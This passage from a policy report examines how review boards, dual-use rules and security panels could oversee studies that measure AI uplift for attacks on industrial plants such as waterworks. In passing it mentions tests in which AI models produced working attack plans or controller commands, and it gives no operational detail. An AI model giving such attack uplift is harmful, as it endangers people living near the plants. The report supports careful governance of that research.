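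The engineer who grades the plans needs about half an hour for each one, so the study pays her for 20 hours at a fixed rate that does not depend on the scores she gives. These terms matter partly because review boards mainly protect research subjects, and a paid grader may not count as one. Her agreement with the study therefore has to contain the protections she needs.

An engineer who works for a plant operator and grades attack plans for a study might read one that would probably work at her own plant, for a reason she knows only from her job. If she declines to grade it and a retired engineer scores it instead, she protects her employer's secret. But her employer would still expect her to report the weakness, while the study expects her to keep the plan confidential.

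Before an engineer starts work on the study, the researchers should agree with her on what she may tell her employer if she finds a weakness in its plant. A sensible agreement lets her say, in her own words, that part of the plant needs checking, as long as she does not describe the attack plan. She doesn't have to tell the researchers that she has done so. If she thinks other plants may share the weakness, she can tell the study's government contact without naming her own plant.

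If the company had refused permission, the researchers should have found another grader instead of asking her to take part secretly. They could have used someone who had retired more recently, or accepted that their panel's knowledge was a few years old and said so in the paper.

Once the engineer has finished grading the plans, the researchers close her account. The custodian deletes her work history but keeps her name on a sealed list until the plans have been destroyed, because investigators would need to know who had read them if they leaked. In the published paper, the researchers say only that one grader was a working water engineer with no connection to the source plants.

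## Whether review boards treat the work as dual-use research

American university researchers who want people to write attack plans normally need permission from an institutional review board (IRB), the committee that reviews research on human subjects. The IRB examines how the study affects its participants, but it has little authority to consider how a leaked plan could harm people who live near a plant. U.S. dual-use rules address the misuse of results, but they cover only the life sciences.

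### What an IRB may consider

Most institutional review boards (IRBs) follow the Common Rule, a regulation that many federal agencies share. Under the *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) from the Department of Health and Human Services, an IRB can approve a study only if the risks to subjects are reasonable in relation to any benefits to them and to the importance of the knowledge the study should produce. Under the same paragraph, 45 CFR 46.111(a)(2), IRBs should not count "possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research" among the risks. Its only example is an effect on public policy. The Justice Department's version, in eCFR's *Criteria for IRB approval of research*, had almost the same wording in July 2026.

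The clause makes sense for policy effects. Without it, an IRB could block a study because its members disliked the laws the study might support. For example, a developer could relax a safeguard because a study found no uplift, and an IRB is poorly placed to decide whether that would be wise.

It is less clear that the clause on long-range effects covers a leak. The Common Rule defines research as work designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge, and in a plant study that knowledge is how much AI helps people plan attacks. The attack plans themselves are raw data that a thief could use the day after the study ended, so an IRB could reasonably conclude that their theft is not a long-range effect of applying the study's findings.

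Even then, the IRB would face another obstacle, because the approval test weighs risks to subjects. A subject is a living person about whom researchers obtain information, and a plant study obtains none about the neighbours. The IRB may count knowledge that makes a widely used AI model safer as a benefit of the study, but the test does not require it to count the danger to people near the plant as a risk.

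IRB reporting requirements do cover risks to outsiders, but they apply only after something has gone wrong. An IRB must have procedures for promptly reporting unanticipated problems that involve risks "to subjects or others". A leak of attack plans would probably qualify, although researchers who had listed it as a known risk might argue that it was anticipated.

### What the IRB would approve

An IRB still has plenty to review within these limits. In Amazon's study, Gupta and colleagues gave participants a profile of their imaginary attacker's life history and path to radicalisation, and had them write in the first person, with phrases such as "I will acquire". An IRB would ask whether this might distress participants, whether they could stop without losing their pay, and what could happen to someone whose name appeared on a leaked plan.

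IRBs also check, where appropriate, that researchers protect participants' privacy and keep data confidential. If researchers do this by encrypting the whole document, they help protect the plant too. But an IRB concerned only with participants could be satisfied if researchers just removed the participants' names, which does nothing to protect the plant.

Some studies that ask participants to plan attacks on industrial plants might not get a full review. The Common Rule exempts certain "benign behavioral interventions" with adults, which must be brief, harmless, painless and unlikely to have a lasting bad effect on the subjects. HHS gives playing an online game and solving puzzles as examples. Writing an attack plan over two days might also qualify, if two days counts as brief. The conditions all concern the participants, so a study can qualify whether they are solving a puzzle or planning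 how to make a waterworks fail.

If researchers record names and a leak could damage participants' careers, the exemption still requires a limited review, but only of privacy and confidentiality. Researchers lose the exemption if they mislead participants about the nature of the study, unless the participants agreed in advance that they might be misled. Secretly putting an impossible device in the plant dossier could count as misleading them.

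Graders and scenario writers are harder to classify because they give information about plans and plants, and usually not about themselves. *Review of Third-Party Research Risk* (2021) records a workshop held by OHRP, the federal office that oversees the Common Rule. Daniel Nelson, who had directed human research protection at the Environmental Protection Agency, described a similar case there, in which officials are interviewed about their organisations' policies. He said the officials might look like mere "conduits of information", but the results could still hurt them.

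Tests of AI models have no human subjects, so the Common Rule did not require an institutional review board to review the Frenos tests or PLCBench. The Frenos tests produced many successful attack plans, and in PLCBench, AI agents found commands that worked on real controllers.

The Common Rule applies only to research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, so it usually doesn't cover a study that a company funds itself. Aguirre and colleagues ran their trial for UK AISI, a British government body rather than a US agency. Federal agencies can also decide that operational work in support of intelligence, defence or homeland security is not research, so a security agency could run something very like an uplift study without sending it to an IRB.

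### The argument that outsiders count

In *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm* (2022), SACHRP, a committee that advises the health secretary, recommends that IRBs identify and try to reduce risks to people who are not subjects. It is most concerned about those who do not know about the risk and cannot protect themselves. One of its examples is a study of recycled wastewater in student housing, where the residents have consented but their visitors have not.

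People who live near a plant fit this description well. SACHRP also points out that the US government gave reparations to the infected partners and children of men in the Tuskegee syphilis study, so the government has already accepted that researchers' responsibilities extend beyond their subjects.

This is a persuasive moral argument, but it would not give an IRB much power over attack plans. SACHRP can only advise, and it acknowledges that IRBs lack a clear regulatory mandate to consider outsiders. When it discusses harm from a study's findings, it mainly means harm to the subjects' own community, such as stigma that the community might suffer.

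SACHRP suggests that IRBs consider how likely, serious and foreseeable a harm is, and how directly the research would cause it. The harm from a leaked attack plan is serious and easy to foresee, but it is unlikely and would happen only if a thief took the plan and somebody then used it, so two careful IRBs could easily disagree.

There is a further problem with SACHRP's recommendation that IRBs review risks to outsiders only when they are greater than "minimal", which roughly means greater than the risks of daily life. In the earlier invented example, keeping 120 attack plans together with their scores added 0.03 per cent to the chance of a successful attack on a food factory over ten years. Suppose the attack would seriously injure 50 of the 5,000 people who live or work nearby. Each person's added risk is:

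0.0003 × (50 ÷ 5,000) = 3 in a million

That risk is tiny compared with the ordinary risks of ten years of life. An IRB that applied the threshold to one person at a time would have no reason to look further, even though the researchers would be accepting a 3 in 10,000 chance of 50 serious injuries.

According to the OHRP workshop's agenda, there were no regulatory requirements to protect third parties and no accepted structure for doing so. Nir Eyal, a bioethicist who moderated the first session, noted that some people might think third parties deserve even more protection than subjects. But the organisers excluded risks that come from the knowledge a study produces, so the first session dealt mostly with risks such as infection and loss of privacy.

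### Dual-use rules written for biology

American dual-use policy addresses the chance that somebody will misuse a study's results, which an IRB usually leaves out. In 2012, the government told agencies to look for "dual use research of concern" among the life sciences projects they funded, and in 2014 it set out similar duties for research institutions.

*Dual Use Research of Concern*, from the University of Colorado Colorado Springs, explains that under the 2014 policy a project had to involve at least one of 15 listed agents to qualify. Reviewers then asked whether it might produce any of seven listed effects. A study of attacks on industrial controllers would not have reached the second step because it involves none of the listed agents.

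The general definition came much closer to covering attack plans for industrial plants. According to *Dual-Use Research*, it covered life sciences research likely to provide knowledge that people could directly misapply to threaten public health, materiel or national security, among other things. An effective attack plan for a waterworks would meet this definition if it were not limited to the life sciences.

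The US government revised the system in 2024 with a policy covering both dual-use research and pathogens that might cause a pandemic. In May 2025, Executive Order 14292 suspended federal funding for research that might involve dangerous gain-of-function work, which makes a biological agent more harmful or harder to control. The order also called for a new policy, which the government issued more than 14 months later.

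That policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dates from 20 July 2026 and replaces the 2012, 2014 and 2024 policies. It replaces the fixed lists with a judgement about risk, but its two main categories cover only the life sciences. The gain-of-function rules require a biological agent, and the rules on risky research abroad apply only to life sciences research, which the policy defines as the study or use of living organisms, viruses or their products.

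The gain-of-function rules would not cover a plan to attack the controllers at a sewage works, even though the works uses bacteria, because the plan would not make the bacteria more dangerous. They also leave out most purely computational biology, although a White House office will convene a group to monitor how biology and AI interact.

The US government includes information hazards among the possible "significant negative societal consequences" of research, and it wants cybersecurity experts on the national body that will review risky proposals. The same reasoning would apply equally well to research on attacking industrial plants, but the government's definitions do not cover such research.

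This policy would mostly not apply to a company's private study, even if the study concerned biology. The US government can enforce the policy by withdrawing federal money and barring an institution from life sciences funding for up to five years. It only encourages institutions without such funding to follow similar procedures, and it acknowledges that stopping dangerous work everywhere would require further legislation.

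The new review system is also still being set up. *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice from the National Institutes of Health, gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to establish the national review body and until 17 November to publish guidance. Universities with federal life sciences funding have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees, so this would be an awkward time to ask the same people to learn about industrial pumps and controllers.

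### Wider systems in Germany, the EU and computer security

German universities and research institutes have committees for the ethics of security-relevant research. The German Research Foundation, which is the country's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, the national academy, recommended them in 2014. The committees cover research in any field if others could directly misuse it to cause serious harm to people, property or the environment. A study that produced realistic attack plans would fall within their scope. But the committees mainly give advice, and a company running its own study has no reason to consult one unless it works with an institution that has one.

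Applicants to Horizon Europe, the European Union's research programme for 2021 to 2027, have to state whether their work could provide knowledge that others might use for crime or terrorism. Researchers proposing to produce attack plans for an industrial plant would have to answer yes. The European Commission can then send the proposal for a security review and write conditions into the grant, such as limits on who sees the results. It has no such control over studies that companies fund themselves.

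Computer security has its own ethical guide, the Menlo Report, which the US Department of Homeland Security published in 2012. It adapts the principles of medical research ethics to computing and asks researchers to consider everyone their work might harm, including people who never took part. This standard is much closer to what a plant study needs than the Common Rule's approval test. But compliance is voluntary, and no committee enforces it.

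Two leading conferences can enforce ethical standards by rejecting papers. USENIX Security required every paper submitted for its 2025 meeting to discuss ethics. Reviewers for the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy can refer papers that worry them to its research ethics committee. These rules may make researchers who hope to publish there more careful, but reviewers see a paper only after participants have written the attack plans.

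| System | Trigger | Powers | A company's private study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Rule | Human subjects, in research a US agency conducts, supports or regulates | An IRB can require changes or refuse approval | Usually outside |
| US life sciences policy of 2026 | Risky work with biological agents, or risky life sciences research abroad | Agencies can refuse or withdraw funding | Mostly outside, even in biology |
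| German committees | Risk of serious, direct misuse in any field | Mainly advice to researchers and their institution | Outside, unless it has a partner with a committee |
| EU research funding | An application for EU money | The Commission can set conditions or refuse the grant | Outside, unless the EU helps to fund it |
| Menlo Report | Researchers choose to follow it | None | The company may adopt it |
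| USENIX Security and IEEE Security and Privacy | Somebody submits a paper | Reviewers can reject the paper | Covered only if the company submits one |

A company could begin a private plant study without approval from any of these systems. A German university or an EU-funded team would at least have to consider misuse, whereas an American university could meet its federal obligations with an ordinary IRB review.

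### What uplift studies report

Published uplift studies contain little evidence that any board has considered the danger to outsiders. Gupta and colleagues do not mention an IRB, an ethics committee or participants' consent. Amazon may well have arranged all three, and a paper about methods could have left them out. Gupta and colleagues do write that researchers "cannot and must not permit" attack plans to be carried out outside a controlled setting, but they do not discuss a similar ethical limit on writing or keeping the plans.

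Gupta and colleagues also compare 11 uplift studies, including their own. Their table lists each study's subject, size, design, statistics, findings and AI models, but not its ethics review.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* is much clearer about its review. A human subjects board at Los Alamos National Laboratory approved the design and all experimental protocols before anyone enrolled. The ten participants gave written consent and completed the training required to work in the laboratory. All ten worked for Los Alamos, so the board had good reason to ask whether they felt free to refuse.

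The participants tried to make ordinary laboratory bacteria produce a precursor of insulin, a harmless task that uses some of the skills a malicious person might need. The board therefore did not have to consider a collection of attack plans. Safety is the paper's first criterion for choosing a task, but this refers to the safety of the people in the room. The paper also notes that research without federal funding may not need formal review, but recommends seeking it anyway because it makes the work more legitimate.

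RAND's IRB reviewed Paskov and colleagues' project, which interviewed people who run uplift studies, and found it exempt. The researchers still obtained consent, deleted the recordings after transcription and cleared every quotation with the speaker. None of the nine challenges they drew from the interviews concerns ethics review, but their questions were about methods, so this is only weak evidence that the interviewees had no trouble with ethics review.

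Papers could easily report more, including which body approved the treatment of participants, whether anyone independent assessed the danger of the plans, and whether that person could have stopped the study.

### Should dual-use review cover plant studies?

The best reason for extending dual-use review is that people who live near the plant have no say in the risk they face and usually get no direct benefit from the study. Participants can refuse to take part, and the AI developer learns something useful. Somebody who does not need the study to go ahead should therefore decide whether the risk to the neighbours is acceptable. The government already accepts this reasoning for risky biology research.

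Attack plans for industrial plants justify a lighter review than research on dangerous pathogens receives. A laboratory accident could start an outbreak that spreads around the world, but an attack plan does harm only if somebody uses it, and the damage will usually stay near one plant. The case for lighter review is weaker when a single plan fits dozens of plants.

The rule for when to seek a lighter review should be simple. Researchers could seek one whenever people or AI models will produce attack plans specific to a real plant or a realistic fictional one. The same should apply to a simulation that records working attacks on commercial controllers. A test in which a model only counts devices in a configuration file would not need review.

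Most IRBs lack the expertise to review attack plans as dual-use research. A doctor or psychologist cannot be expected to know whether a plan for one water plant would work at another. The Common Rule allows an IRB to invite an outside specialist, but the specialist cannot vote. A university could make an operational technology engineer a full member, but most of the studies the IRB reviews would be outside the engineer's field, and the IRB would still have to follow the Common Rule's clause against weighing the long-range effects of applying research findings. If an ordinary IRB were given more responsibility without a change in its rules, it would probably either approve or refuse such studies automatically.

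Delay is a serious drawback of review. The US government wants its new biology review body to finish within 90 days, or 30 in urgent cases, but RAND's trial was out of date within a month of publication. Reviewers could reduce the delay by approving the plant, the storage arrangements and the choice of graders once, and letting the team substitute a newer model later. They would need to review the study again only if the change affected the hazard, for example if participants switched from a chatbot to an agent that could run commands.

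Reviewers could also leak the material they are supposed to protect, but they add little risk. The review takes place before any attack plans exist, and although reviewers need to see the plant dossier, so does everyone else in the study. Suppose 200 participants and 20 graders read it, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 19.8 per cent. Five reviewers would raise it to 20.2 per cent, but they could more than offset this by persuading the researchers to show the full dossier to fewer people.

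The paperwork is a more realistic problem, because IRBs have to keep records and a public university might have to release some of them. Researchers should give the IRB a general description of the plant and keep the dossier out of its files.

Companies without a review board are the hardest to oversee. The Common Rule allows an institution to rely on an IRB it does not run, so a company can pay an outside one, but it can also keep looking until it finds a lenient one. Congress could require independent review of private studies, though that would be a large step for research that has barely begun. Until then, developers could refuse to supply a model with its safeguards removed unless an independent panel had approved the study. That would not stop anyone from using public models or a developer from testing its own.

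### A separate security panel

Researchers could ask a small panel of specialists to assess the danger to everyone else, while the IRB continues to protect participants. The Common Rule allows a university's officials to reject a study that its IRB has approved, so a university could require approval from both the IRB and the panel without a change in the law.

The panel would resemble the advisory boards that Expert A proposed to Paskov and colleagues, which might draw on national security advisers for a study of bioterrorism. A plant study would need process engineers more than security officials, because the main questions are technical. A reasonable panel might have five members: two engineers from the relevant industry, a specialist in OT security, someone who knows how to store sensitive data, and a local emergency planner who can speak for people near plants.

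Before recruitment, the panel would ask:

- Does the study pass the necessity test?
- How many real plants might the plans fit?
- Who will read the dossier, the plans and the scores, and when will the researchers destroy them?
- Whom will the researchers tell if a participant finds a weakness in a real plant?

The panel needs the power to reject a study, or at least to require changes, because a team under pressure to publish can ignore advice. It should also be able to stop a study if the plans turn out to be more dangerous than expected. Under the Common Rule, an IRB that rejects a study must give its reasons and let the researchers respond. A security panel should do the same, since its members might otherwise refuse anything that could embarrass them if it leaked.

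Some of the engineers could hold government security clearances, which would let officials discuss classified threats with them. The engineers might learn that attackers were already interested in a certain type of plant, and steer the study away from it. But a clearance is not evidence that someone understands water treatment. Many cleared engineers also work for agencies, defence contractors or plant operators, so they may have their own reasons to want a study stopped or its results withheld.

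A cleared engineer might also be unable to explain an objection. If the engineer says only that a certain type of plant is off limits, the researchers cannot tell whether the reason is good. This may be tolerable when they can easily switch to another fictional plant, but it is not an acceptable way to reject a whole study, because nobody outside the agency could challenge the decision. One or two cleared members are therefore enough, and the rest of the panel should be able to work from unclassified material.

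Finding five suitable people without conflicts of interest will be difficult, especially if the study also needs graders from the same small profession. Several universities could share a panel, which would give its members more experience and make it harder for one institution to pressure them. A company could use it too, provided its paper names the panel and states whether another panel had already rejected the study. The sponsor should pay reviewers a fixed fee, as it would graders.

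Under the government's biology policy, a national body may audit up to a quarter of the proposals whose authors declare no dangerous gain-of-function work. A security panel shared by member universities could check a similar sample of the AI studies that their researchers decide don't need a review. This would catch some honest mistakes, such as assuming that a plant is harmless because it is fictional.

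The panel and the IRB will sometimes disagree. For example, the panel may want a list of everyone who has read the plans, while the IRB may want the researchers to delete participants' names as soon as possible. They could agree to add participants' names to the sealed list that a custodian keeps for graders. The IRB should then make sure participants know about the list before they consent, since some may not want to be on it.
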